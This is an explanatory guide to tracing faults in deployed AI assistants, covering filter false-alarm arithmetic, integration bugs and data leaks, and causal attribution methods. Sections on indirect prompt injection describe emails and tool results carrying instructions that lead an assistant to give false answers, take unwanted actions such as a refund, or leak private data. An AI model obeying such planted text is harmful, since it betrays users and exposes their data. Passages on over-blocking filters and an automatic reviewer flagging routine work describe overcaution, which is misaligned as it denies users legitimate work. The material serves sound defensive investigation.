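Suppose a filter checks one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,945 blocks are correct, or 16%. The filter is right about 99.5% of harmless requests, but there are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one. In general, if h is the harmful share of requests, c the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags:

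share of blocks that are correct = hc ÷ (hc + (1 − h)f)

If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, about 2% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. If 1,000 were harmful and the wrong-flag rate fell to 0.05%, 66% would be correct. An investigator who knows only that a filter blocked a customer therefore has little reason to suspect the customer.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each harmless message independently has a 0.5% chance of being blocked, someone who sends 20 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

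### What published error rates measure

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives one of the few detailed sets of figures for production traffic. The classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first generation raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Anthropic reports that its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, a tenth of the rate in the example above.

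The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), instead describes the newer figure, 0.05%, as the flag rate from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores real traffic but doesn't block anything. A flag rate counts correct flags as well as mistakes, so the false-alarm rate could be lower than 0.05%. The flag rate also limits how much of the traffic could have been harmful. At 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 flags, so if the filter catches 95% of harmful requests, at most about 526 of the million could be harmful.

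These rates also depend partly on the threshold a company chooses. For several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of a standard collection of conversations. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also blocked more ordinary users.

A classifier's false alarm rate can vary widely with the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that its first generation of classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. A camera shop that sells darkroom chemicals might therefore get many more false alarms than the provider's average suggests.

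Some companies count sessions instead of requests. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If every session had 20 requests, each equally and independently likely to trigger the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. This conversion is only a rough guide because flags probably cluster. A biologist, for example, may trigger the filter repeatedly in one session. OpenAI gives no figure for its cybersecurity rerouting but expects it to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

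### The 2026 complaints about Gemini

Even a very low error rate produces many complaints in a product with millions of users, so complaints alone don't show that a filter has changed. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) attributes a wave of complaints to an update of the Gemini app around 26 August. Users reported blocks on harmless fiction and roleplay, and one said they got a "security risk" warning after asking about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

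The cause is unconfirmed. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models", and a new model that refuses more often would explain the complaints just as well as a stricter filter. The AI Downside also cites a tester's report that the filters block harmless work and miss explicit images, but the tester posted it on 9 August, more than two weeks before the update, so it can't show what the update did. If the report is accurate, some of the problems began before the update. The fall in the rating shows that reviewers were unhappy, but unhappy users are more likely to write reviews, and the rating can't show whether the filter, the model or another layer was responsible.

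### Comparing the raw and delivered text

The shop has records that Gemini's users lacked. Its engineers should compare the model's raw output with the delivered message. They should also compare what the customer typed with what the model received, because a rewritten request can lead to a normal answer to the wrong question.

The shop's "raw" output may already have passed through the provider's filter. With Claude, part of an answer can come from a different model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a deployer can have a fallback model take over when a classifier stops a request. If the product displays the answer as it arrives and the classifier stops it partway through, the fallback model continues from the first model's text. If the product waits for the complete answer, the fallback model starts again without that text. An engineer who replays the request in the other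 mode may therefore get a different result for a reason unrelated to the original fault.

### Reading the verdict and score

The next record to check is the filter's decision. When one of Claude's classifiers declines a request, the API returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. If the shop's code doesn't handle that stop reason, the customer may see an empty box or a stock apology.

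According to an older Anthropic guide, the model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason. The response also has a category field that identifies the classifier that acted, with values such as "cyber" and "bio". When the field is empty, the engineers can't tell from it whether a classifier or the model declined.

The category of a block can point to a cause in another layer. One of Claude's classifiers blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a system prompt that asks for a "reasoning" field in every answer can set it off. In that case the filter is working as designed, and the shop needs to change its prompt. The text that triggers a block may also come from a document. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover memory, connected services, search results and files as well as the user's message.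 If customers get refusals only when they ask about returns, the engineers should run the filter on the returns page by itself.

Investigators can tell which model answered from the model name in the response. Claude's API normally marks the point where a fallback model takes over, but for about an hour afterwards it can send later messages in that conversation straight to the fallback model without a new marker. Someone who looks for the marker only in the message a customer complained about could miss the switch, although the usage record still lists the fallback model.

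If the shop runs its own classifier, it should store the score as well as the verdict. If the link check blocks scores above 0.70 and gave the unfamiliar address 0.68, lowering the threshold slightly might help. A score of 0.03 would mean that the classifier detected nothing wrong, so the shop would need a better classifier or a list of permitted sites. Claude's refusal record includes a category and an explanation but no score, so a deployer can't tell a near miss from a complete miss by the provider's filter.

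### Checking the version and threshold history

Filters can change while the model stays the same. A writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model, but got a normal answer to the same question soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the biology classifier in August 2026 reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Someone who compared Fable's biology answers from July and September could easily have mistaken the filter change for an improvement in the model.

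The update reached Anthropic's own services first and cloud platforms such as Bedrock later. Until the cloud platforms had it, two hosts with identical weights could handle the same request differently. An engineer who compares hosts to find a faulty server therefore needs to compare filter versions too.

A filter can also have its own prompt. Vaughan (2026) describes a release of Codex CLI on 9 July that gave its automatic reviewer new instructions. The reviewer began to flag routine work as dangerous, for example by treating uploads of code to a developer's own private storage as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later. The shop's version history should therefore include a filter's model, prompt and threshold as well as its rules, so that engineers can rerun the saved message through the version of the filter that was running when the customer received it. If the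 filter checks questions and answers together, the test has to include both.

### Confirming that the filter ran

When a verdict is missing, the filter may have timed out, crashed or never received the message, so the gap doesn't mean that the filter found the text safe. If the shop delivered 10,000 replies and has only 9,940 verdicts from a filter that should check every reply, it has to explain why the other 60 are missing. Some gaps are normal. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage system in which a classifier that used less compute checked everything and passed only about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one, so most requests should have had no second verdict.

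Engineers can test the live route with a harmless message that they have set the filter to block. They should also run the test with the filter unavailable, to see whether the product delivers the reply anyway (fails open) or withholds it (fails closed). For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed when review is unavailable". A shop may reasonably deliver an unchecked reply about opening hours, but it should hold a link or refund approval until it can be checked.

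If Claude's fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so customers may see more refusals at busy times even though the classifier is flagging the same share of requests.

### Is a missed message the filter's fault?

When a harmful message reaches a customer, one layer produced it and, usually, a filter let it through. Suppose the assistant writes a false approval in 2% of its replies about refunds, and a filter that checks replies against the order record misses 5% of those. Customers then receive a false approval in one of every 1,000 refund replies, compared with one in 50 if the filter is switched off. Halving either the assistant's error rate or the filter's miss rate would halve the number of false approvals customers receive, so there is no reason in these figures to call only the assistant a cause.

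There is still a good reason not to blame every filter that a bad message passed. The shop's abuse check had no reason to stop a polite sentence about a refund. Even a filter meant to catch a certain kind of message will miss some while working as specified, as it did with the 50 harmful requests in the earlier table. If investigators count every such miss as a cause, nearly every report will list the filter, and the people who maintain the help pages or the connector may feel less pressure to fix them.

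Investigators can reasonably call the filter a contributing factor when it did worse than its owner had reason to expect. A link check that timed out, ran with an old word list or had its threshold raised on Friday fits that description and can be repaired. An expected miss belongs in the report as a known limit of the protection. The shop can still decide that the filter misses too much, but tightening it would also block more harmless requests. If a lower threshold raised the catch rate in the example from 95% to 98% and the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 1%, the filter would stop 30 more harmful requests and block 4,995 more harmless ones.

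Even if the filter is easy to repair, the engineers need to examine both the filter and the source of the bad message. The filter's log may also help them date the original fault. If the link check blocked the same address 40 times before it missed one, the assistant was producing the bad message before any customer saw it, and the engineers should look for a change that came before the first block.

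## Testing integrations that add or alter content

If the filter ran and passed the refund message unchanged, the engineers still have to check the shop's integrations, which are the link to the order database, the ticketing plug-in and the chat window. An integration can show the customer words that the model never generated, or feed the model text that changes what it generates.

### Before or after the model writes

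GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes the text that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, sends to the model before it generates a response. When a developer asks the assistant about a bug report, the editor adds relevant project files, information about the user and the definition of every available tool to the context. A tool call then adds the report itself. The model may follow an instruction in any part of this text.

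If a ticketing plug-in adds a survey link after the model has finished its reply, the link isn't in the model's context. Rewriting the system prompt won't remove the link, and if the customer asks about it, the assistant may deny having sent one.

Integrations can also deliver one customer's data to another or pass on tool results that are malformed, late or missing, and each of these faults looks different to the user.

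| Fault | What the user sees | What the user may suspect | What to compare first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added before generation | A claim or recommendation in the assistant's usual style | The model made it up | The context and the connector's records |
| Text added after generation | The same words every time, often unrelated to the question | An advertisement or a hacked assistant | The raw output and the displayed text |
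| Another customer's data | Names, titles or orders that belong to a stranger | A stolen account or an invention | The owner of each record and the account that requested it |
| Malformed, late or missing result | Vague advice, a wrong figure or an old status | A careless model | The tool's own reply and what the model received |

Text that an integration adds to one reply can end up in the model's context for the next. This happens if the product saves the delivered message, including the survey link, in the conversation history. When the customer asks another question, the model may then repeat the link in a sentence of its own. An engineer who examines only the second reply will find the link in the context and suspect the data, so it is important to find the first reply that contained it.

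### The tip in the pull request

In March 2026, a colleague of the developer Zach Manson asked GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to fix a typo in a pull request (a proposed change that other developers review). Copilot fixed the typo, but a sentence also appeared in the pull request's description recommending Raycast, another company's search tool, as a way to start Copilot tasks.

At first, several people in pavo-etc's Hacker News thread *Copilot edited an ad into my PR* suspected Raycast's integration, and one suggested prompt injection. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) also considered Raycast a possible source. A Raycast employee replied in the Hacker News thread that the company had known nothing about the ad.

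A hidden comment in the pull request's source text was better evidence, because it marked the start of Copilot's "tips". A search found the same sentence about Raycast in about 11,000 pull requests. According to heise online's *Advertisement or tip?*, similar tips for various products appeared in 1.5 million. A model generating each tip separately would have varied the wording, so the identical sentences and the hidden comment point to a template.

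One commenter thought a copy on GitLab, a rival of GitHub, showed that Raycast was responsible. But another noticed that GitLab had tagged the copy as imported, presumably from GitHub. A text may turn up on a different site from the one where software added it.

GitHub then told Windows Latest (2026) that a "programming logic issue" was to blame. It had meant the tips only for pull requests that Copilot created, but they also appeared in some that people had created and then asked Copilot to edit. The timing supports this. Six days before the complaint, GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) had announced that Copilot could now change an existing pull request, where previously it would open a new pull request on top of the existing one. If the code added a tip to every pull request Copilot worked on, the tips would have appeared only in Copilot's own pull requests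 until that change.

The bug explains where the tip appeared but not why it existed. In a comment quoted by heise online, Tim Rogers, who worked on the Copilot agent, acknowledged that GitHub had deliberately put tips in Copilot's own pull requests and called this "the wrong judgement call". GitHub removed the tips. The public evidence strongly suggests that code inserted the tip after generation, although a model could also copy it exactly if its instructions contained it.

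### Suggestions that people took for advertisements

A similar argument about ChatGPT had begun in December 2025, when it suggested installing the fitness company Peloton's app during unrelated conversations. TechSpot (2025) quotes the first public explanation, from Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of an AI startup: "Wow, ChatGPT is already showing ads?" OpenAI's Daniel McAuley replied that the message was only an app suggestion with "no financial component," though an irrelevant and confusing one.

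OpenAI's leaders then responded in different tones. TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025) quotes Nick Turley, who said that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, conceded that the company "fell short" and said it had turned off this kind of suggestion. Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, reported that such suggestions had also promoted the retailer Target.

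The established explanation is therefore that an unpaid suggestion feature chose badly, although only OpenAI could confirm that nobody paid. This doesn't show which layer made the choice. Chen said the company would improve "the model's precision", which could refer to the chat model that writes the answers or to a separate one that picks apps. If the chat model picks them, the conversation and the system prompt could affect the choice. If a separate system does, an investigator could search the chat model's context for Peloton and find nothing.

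OpenAI has been clearer about the real advertisements it began testing in 2026. According to its help page, they "run on separate systems from our chat model", and OpenAI labels them as sponsored and sets them apart visually from the answer. If a user reports a strange answer with a strange advertisement below it, the two probably need separate investigations.

### One customer's data on another's screen

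On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT users found titles in their chat histories that they hadn't written. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT temporarily shut down after bug exposed users' chat histories* (2023), they wondered whether someone had hacked them or ChatGPT. OpenAI's first status-page notice, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), mentioned only "an issue with the ChatGPT web experience".

The cause turned out to be a bug in redis-py, an open-source library. OpenAI used it to fetch user information from Redis, a fast temporary store that saves the servers from asking the main database every time. The requests shared a pool of connections, and the failure took four steps:

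1. One user's request went out on a connection.
2. The server cancelled the request before collecting the reply, so the reply stayed in the connection.
3. The connection went back into the pool, and a request for another user picked it up.
4. That request collected the first user's reply.

Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes it was the expected type and the product accepted it as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a server change that inadvertently caused many more cancellations.

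The same bug may have exposed payment-related information belonging to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong subscribers.

Replaying one user's request would almost never reproduce such a fault, because the fault also requires another user to cancel a request. A better test uses two accounts with distinctive invented chat titles. Engineers send and cancel many requests from the first account under heavy load, and search everything the second account receives for the first account's titles. OpenAI's repairs included a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it. Running the same check on old logs can identify affected users who never reported a problem.

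The model may also have invented a stranger's details, so the shop should look them up. Suppose its order numbers have eight digits and 200,000 of the 100 million possible numbers are in use. A random invented number would match a real order only 0.2% of the time. If both the number and the buyer's name match, a leak is far more likely. A matching number alone is weaker evidence if the shop numbers its orders in sequence, because a model that miscopies one digit of a real order number could easily produce another customer's.

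Asana, which makes project management software, had a different cross-customer fault in 2025. On 1 May it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI products to outside tools and data. A chatbot could use the server to answer questions about a company's projects, but a bug may have let some users reach other organisations' data.

Asana's first public explanation was "maintenance". *Outage in Asana* (2025), IsDown's copy of the company's status notices, shows that word on 5 June and doesn't mention a bug until 16 June. But the security company UpGuard (2025) reports that Asana identified the bug on 4 June. Asana attributed the exposure to its own code and ruled out a hack. There was no indication that anybody had viewed another company's data.

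To a user, such a leak could look like the model inventing projects, even if the model accurately summarised the data it received. Lyons, a journalist at The Register, noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, so customers learned which layer had failed but not how.

### Results that are late, malformed or missing

A missing tool result doesn't always produce an error message. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a support agent that bases its advice on a customer's order history. When the order system limits how many requests it will accept, the agent sometimes can't get the history and offers generic advice instead. The customer has no reason to suspect the order system.

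A result may also be missing because a supplier's supplier failed. On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, disrupted a storage service that Asana's MCP server relied on. Asana (2025) estimates that about 100 users got errors or couldn't reach the server over three hours. Someone using Asana through a chatbot would have seen only the chatbot fail, even though the fault was two companies away, at Cloudflare.

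Even an explicit error message can be misleading. In *API Access Revoked*, Ngoroth describes an AI agent that lost its connection to Asana's MCP server. According to the error message, Asana had revoked the user's access because of "unusual activity". But the same user could reach Asana directly with a personal access token, which suggested that the connector was at fault. An Asana employee replied that the company was investigating a technical issue with the server. The post is undated, so it may not concern the June incident.

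Late and malformed results can be harder to notice. If the order database takes eight seconds to respond and the product times out after five, the model may answer from an old note in the context. If the database records the refund in cents, as 48000, and the connector drops the unit, the assistant may report a refund of $48,000 instead of $480.

The engineers can test for these faults by calling the connector with orders whose status they know, then comparing what the database returns with the text that reaches the model. In separate tests, they should make the connector time out, return an empty result, and return half a record. Each time, the assistant should say that it couldn't check the order. If it describes a refund anyway, the connector needs a clearer error message, and the engineers should test how the model and prompt handle missing information.

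### Instructions inside an email

The hidden instructions of an indirect prompt injection can arrive through any integration that fetches text from outsiders, such as emails, shared files or support tickets. An ordinary question from a user can be enough to make the product fetch the text, so the attacker doesn't have to break in. The product may then give a false answer, take an unwanted action or send private data to the attacker.

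EchoLeak, the 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier, worked through an email containing instructions for the assistant. An investigator could reasonably blame any of four layers. The data contained the instructions, the model followed them, and the filter on incoming text failed to stop them. The integration gave the same assistant access to an outsider's email and the user's confidential files, and the product left a way for the confidential data to get out.

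Published classifications differ for the same reason. Ezell and colleagues attribute such attacks to both contextual and system factors, and they also cite the Copilot exploit when explaining how attackers benefit when an agent has more access than it needs. CoSAI lists indirect prompt injection as a deployment incident, but its category of data incidents includes tampering with a system's inputs to manipulate outcomes, which would equally describe a malicious email.

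Willison (2025) makes a strong case for blaming the integration in his discussion of an attack on an Atlassian MCP server. That connector alone could read private data, take in text from outsiders and post replies that outsiders could see. Willison considers any connector with all three abilities insecure by design, and recommends closing the routes data can leave by.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a filter misses 1% of malicious emails and the model obeys 5% of those it receives. One malicious email in 2,000 then succeeds, so an attacker who sends 6,000 has about a 95% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Removing a route by which data can leave stops theft by that route, however the attacker words the email. It wouldn't prevent the shop's false refund approval, because that harm comes from the sentence the customer reads. The shop would still have to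 deal with the planted text, the model's response to it or the check that should have caught it.

### Finding the injected text afterwards

Most of the methods described earlier for tracing planted documents search a collection of pages. They have less to find when an instruction appears in a single email or tool result than when there are several planted pages, and the instruction may never have been in the collection. Investigators then have to search the trace.

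*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for the source of an error one stage at a time. It compares the user's original request with the prompt that the model effectively received. If their meanings differ too much, a language model judges whether the prompt still reflects the user's intention. Further checks cover the choice of tool, the details sent to it, its output and the final answer. In one example, a flight tool returns a fare of $5,000 and the agent reports $1,000, so the software attributes the error to the model, not the tool. In the shop, the same check would show whether the model misread "pending" or the connector returned "approved". The final report lists a primary cause, any secondary causes and a level of confidence.

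Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 95.1 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest, at 22.6. These scores measure how trustworthy the agents were, not how often the software identified the right cause. One of the five models also judged all the traces, including its own.

The method is also harder to use in a real incident, because it checks each tool against a hidden record of the right answers, which its simulated test environments provide. The shop's database is such a record for orders, but the shop has none for the contents of an email. The judge also has to read the suspicious text, so injected instructions could mislead it, as they misled the judge in RAGForensics.

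The best use of a trace tool's result is to choose which passage to test. Engineers can replace the suspect passage with harmless text of similar length and replay the request, then add the passage to a clean context. If the instruction works in 5% of runs, they need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. They should disconnect live tools during these tests, because an instruction that caused a private data leak the first time could do so again.

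### Isolating one integration

The engineers can compare raw output with displayed text to test integrations as well as filters, but they need a copy of the text after each component that can change it. If the link is absent after the output filter but present after the ticketing plug-in, it entered at the plug-in. They should also save the page's source, because a screenshot of Manson's pull request wouldn't have shown the hidden comment that identified the tip.

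To trace text added before generation, investigators need a label on each piece of context that records the connector, the document or record, the account and the time. The product should store these labels separately from the text. Otherwise an attacker can write "Source: returns desk" at the top of an email, and an investigator may believe it. A label shows how a passage entered the context but not who wrote it. For example, a genuine order record may include a delivery note that the customer typed.

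The engineers can then disable one connector at a time. Switching a connector off may also remove its tool definitions from the context, which may itself change the model's behavior, so it is better to replace the connector with a stand-in that offers the same tool and always returns the same correct result. For a fault that appears in 2% of replies, testing six connectors with 149 replays each would take 894 runs, so the engineers should start with the connectors whose text appears in the bad reply's context.

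When several companies handle a request, the engineers also have to match their logs. Times are a poor way to do this. If the order system handles 20 lookups a second and the companies' clocks may differ by half a second in either direction, about 20 lookups could match one customer's question. A shared request identifier picks out the right one. Suppose the three relevant logs contain these entries:

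| Log | Request identifier | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | L-204 | 10:14:03 | Returned "pending" |
| Connector's supplier | L-204 and C-581 | 10:14:04 | Received "pending", passed on "approved" |
| Shop | C-581 | 10:14:04 | Added "approved" to the context |

The connector changed the status, but only its supplier's log contains both identifiers. Without that log, the shop can't prove that its "approved" and the database's "pending" belong to the same request. To avoid this, the shop can send its own identifier with every lookup and require each supplier to record it and pass it on.

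### When a supplier has the missing log

Asana's customers were in this position in June 2025. A company could review what its own employees had received through the connector, but it couldn't see whether another company had received its data. According to UpGuard, Asana offered customers logs and metadata for their MCP users, and a form to request a list of users whose data others might have read.

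The delay also gave evidence time to expire. Asana notified customers on 16 June about a bug that had probably existed since 1 May. A company that kept its own chatbot records for 30 days would have lost those from the first 16 days of May. Asana also advised customers to "immediately delete" any data belonging to another company. Deletion protects that company, but an investigator may need to know what arrived. Before deleting the data, a customer could record the time, the request identifier and the type of record, and ask Asana to preserve the matching entries.

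While waiting for the supplier, the deployer can narrow down the possible causes by keeping the connector off, checking whether the same account gets the right data without it, and repeating the request with two test accounts if the supplier offers a safe environment. If the faulty version is no longer running, correct results show only that the current version works. The deployer should ask the supplier which requests returned records from the wrong organisation, which version handled them, and how far back the logs go.

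The deployer's own records also have to support its public statements. An Asana customer that found no other customers' data in its chatbot logs could report that for the dates the logs covered, but it couldn't say that nobody else had received its data, because only Asana's logs could show that.

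## When several layers cause the failure together

Tests that change one layer at a time work well when only one layer is at fault. But Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a failure can come from a genuine defect, chance, environmental conditions, or an interaction among these. When two layers interact, each can pass its own test while the product keeps failing.

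### Two changes that do little harm alone

Suppose the shop's engineers find two possible causes of the refund message: the assistant had read the stale help page that promises automatic refunds under $500, and the system prompt contained the manager's new line about confirming refunds. The engineers replay the recorded request 200 times with each combination of prompt and page, and count the false approvals.

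| | Current page | Stale page |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 0 of 200 (0%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| New prompt | 2 of 200 (1%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

Each change probably contributes part of the mistake. With only the stale page, the model nearly always follows the order record and says the refund is pending. With only the new prompt, it looks for a refund to confirm and finds none. With both, it has an instruction to confirm a refund and a page that seems to justify doing so. If the two changes acted independently, the engineers would expect false approvals in about 3% of replies (1 − 0.99 × 0.98). The other 37 percentage points come from the combination.

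Now suppose two teams each test only their own part, with everything else in its old, working state. The web team tries the stale page with the old prompt 20 times and has a 67% chance of seeing no false approvals. The team that maintains the prompt tries the new line with the current page 20 times and has an 82% chance of seeing none. More likely than not, both teams report that their part works.

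Undoing one change in the faulty product misleads in the opposite direction. Restoring the old prompt cuts false approvals from 40% to 2%, so the prompt appears to cause 95% of them. Replacing the page cuts them from 40% to 1%, so the page appears to cause 97.5%. Both measurements are correct, but the percentages add up to 192.5% because each includes the failures that needed both changes.

If either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, like the old refund rule that appeared on two help pages, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. A change can also expose an older fault, as when Anthropic removed a workaround that had been hiding the compiler bug. Undoing such a change stops the failure but leaves the older fault in place.

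### Dividing the failure rate into Shapley shares

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids the double counting. The calculation goes through every order in which the changes could be made, one at a time, and credits each change with the increase that follows it. A change's share is its average credit across all the orders.

| Order | Credited to the prompt | Credited to the page |
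|---|---|---|
| Prompt first, then page | 1 − 0 = 1 | 40 − 1 = 39 |
| Page first, then prompt | 40 − 2 = 38 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | 19.5 points | 20.5 points |

The shares add up to 40 points, the whole difference between the old product and the faulty one. The page's share is slightly larger, but the engineers shouldn't conclude from this that the page contributed more. With two changes, the gap between the shares always equals the gap between the results for each change alone, which here are 2% and 1%. Those results come from four and two bad answers, a difference that chance could easily produce.

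The calculation needs the failure rate for every combination of suspects, and each added suspect doubles the number of combinations. Five layers have 32 combinations, which take 6,400 runs at 200 replays each. Ten suspects have 1,024 combinations. Software usually samples some of the possible orders instead of trying them all.

### Why the shares don't settle what to fix

Fixing one part can remove nearly all of the failures even when its share is about half. If the shop answers 1,000 refund questions a week, it sends about 400 false approvals. Restoring the old prompt alone would leave about 20, and replacing the page alone would leave about 10.

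In another case, either fault is enough by itself, so the failure rate is 40% with one fault or with both. The Shapley shares are then 20 points each, almost the same as before, but repairing only one fault doesn't lower the failure rate. A report that gives only the shares omits this, which is what the shop most needs to know. The report should give all four failure rates, with neither fault, with each fault alone, and with both.

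The choice of repair also depends on factors outside the replay. Restoring the prompt takes a minute, while correcting the page could take longer because there may be copies elsewhere. But customers can read the stale page themselves, so it needs correcting even if the prompt is restored. If the new line stays in the prompt, it could cause another failure when the next page goes out of date. The shop should probably restore the prompt immediately and then correct the page.

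Shares also depend on which factors the engineers count. Suppose the shop had switched off its link check, and a working check would have blocked all of these messages. If the engineers count the missing check as a third factor, the shares become 13.8 points for the check, 13.3 for the page and 12.8 for the prompt, so the page's share falls by a third even though the page hasn't changed.

The shares also cannot show who is responsible, because they are calculated only from failure rates, which contain no information about anyone's duties. The web team may have promised in January to delete the page, or nobody may have asked it to. The manager may have followed the review procedure or bypassed it. The numbers in the table would be the same in each case, even though these facts matter a great deal when deciding whom to hold responsible.

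### Finding the step that settled the outcome

When an agent works through many steps, the interacting causes may be decisions it made at different times. Causal Agent Replay, the method that Shah published in June 2026, can make five kinds of change at a step:

- let the agent choose again, with nothing else altered;
- force a particular action;
- replace a tool's result;
- edit the text the agent has read;
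- swap the model from that step onwards.

An investigator could use the last three to test a connector, a prompt or document, and the model. For each change, the software reports how much the share of bad outcomes differs from the recorded run, with a confidence interval so that a chance shift isn't mistaken for an effect.

Take the agent that obeyed a hidden instruction and refunded an order. With invented figures, letting it choose again at each step might give these results:

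| Step at which the agent chooses again | Bad outcomes | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 28% | −72 points |
| Decides to refund it | 30% | −70 points |
| Sends the money | 100% | 0 |
| Writes the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Restarting at the harmless lookup has the largest effect because it also repeats the decision that follows. Shah's rule is therefore to choose the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, and here it is the decision to refund.

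The rule identifies only one step. If a failure needs two bad decisions, the rule identifies the later one, because choosing again there can still prevent the failure. Shah's software therefore also calculates Shapley shares. In a test with three steps, two of which had to go wrong for the run to fail, it gave those two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about 0. The shares added up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. The single-step effects for the same failure added up to more than the true total, as the shop's two repairs did.

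These results show that the arithmetic works when the answer is known, but Shah tested it only on artificial examples. In a real incident, somebody also has to define what counts as a bad outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah doesn't report how often a replay matches the original run, which an investigator would need to know before relying on a small difference.

### Keeping "multi-cause or unknown" as an answer

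*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company that routinely has to find the causes of its customer-service model's failures. The model learns from these failures, so a wrong diagnosis does lasting damage. If the company blames the model for a broken tool, training teaches the model to work around that tool.

An outside AI model first determines whether a conversation went wrong, then looks for the cause in the model, the written instructions, the tools and connecting code, the inspection process, and infrastructure problems such as timeouts. When possible, the system replays the conversation while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If it can't isolate a cause, it keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown" and holds the case back from training.

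One of their real cases shows why that label is useful. In August 2026 a customer in Saudi Arabia complained of being charged for an order that was never confirmed. The customer named the restaurant, but the tool that identifies orders returned an older order from a different restaurant, and the assistant reported on that order. The customer corrected it. Under its instructions, the assistant then had to ask for the right order and could not reuse the earlier result. It acknowledged the correction in its reply, but the confirmation card below still showed the old order. The customer confirmed the card and reached a human agent without anyone in the conversation having checked the right order.

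The reviewers were highly confident that the assistant had handled the wrong order. But the tool had returned that order three times, so the card reflected the tool's output as well as the model's choice. A two-by-two replay could help here too. The engineers could rerun the case with the right order, with another model, and with both changes. If the original model does well with the right order, and the other model asks the customer again despite the wrong one, either change alone would have prevented this failure.

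Jiang and colleagues also assign a case to a tool's owners if the earliest fault was in the tool, even if the model made mistakes later. This is sensible for training, because the model made its later decisions on bad information, but it doesn't show that the model played no part. Shah's rule selects the latest step that still mattered, so the two rules can point to different steps in the same run without either being wrong.

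The company's overall results also had more than one cause. Over five updates, the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, but engineers were also repairing the surrounding code, so Jiang and colleagues don't credit the model with the whole improvement. They had a better comparison for live traffic, because the company's previous model served other customers through the same code in the same weeks. They don't report how often their attribution process finds the right cause, and they warn that its mistakes pass into training.

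### How well AI judges find the cause

Replays take time and money, so many teams would rather give the trace to an AI model and ask what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When, made up of failed runs by groups of AI agents. The model acting as judge has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. Judges that read the whole conversation at once were better at naming the agent, while those that went through it piece by piece were better at naming the step. The 14% accuracy that Shah cites comes from this benchmark, and *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact figure as 14.2%.

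That figure is now mainly of historical interest. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on one part of the same benchmark, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.516 out of 1. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but judges have clearly improved.

A successor called Who&When Pro appeared in July 2026. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its makers replayed the beginning of a run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. This identifies the cause much more reliably than an annotator's opinion. But because each failure has only one inserted error, a good score is little evidence that a judge can recognise two causes acting together. The runs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps according to Raj and colleagues.

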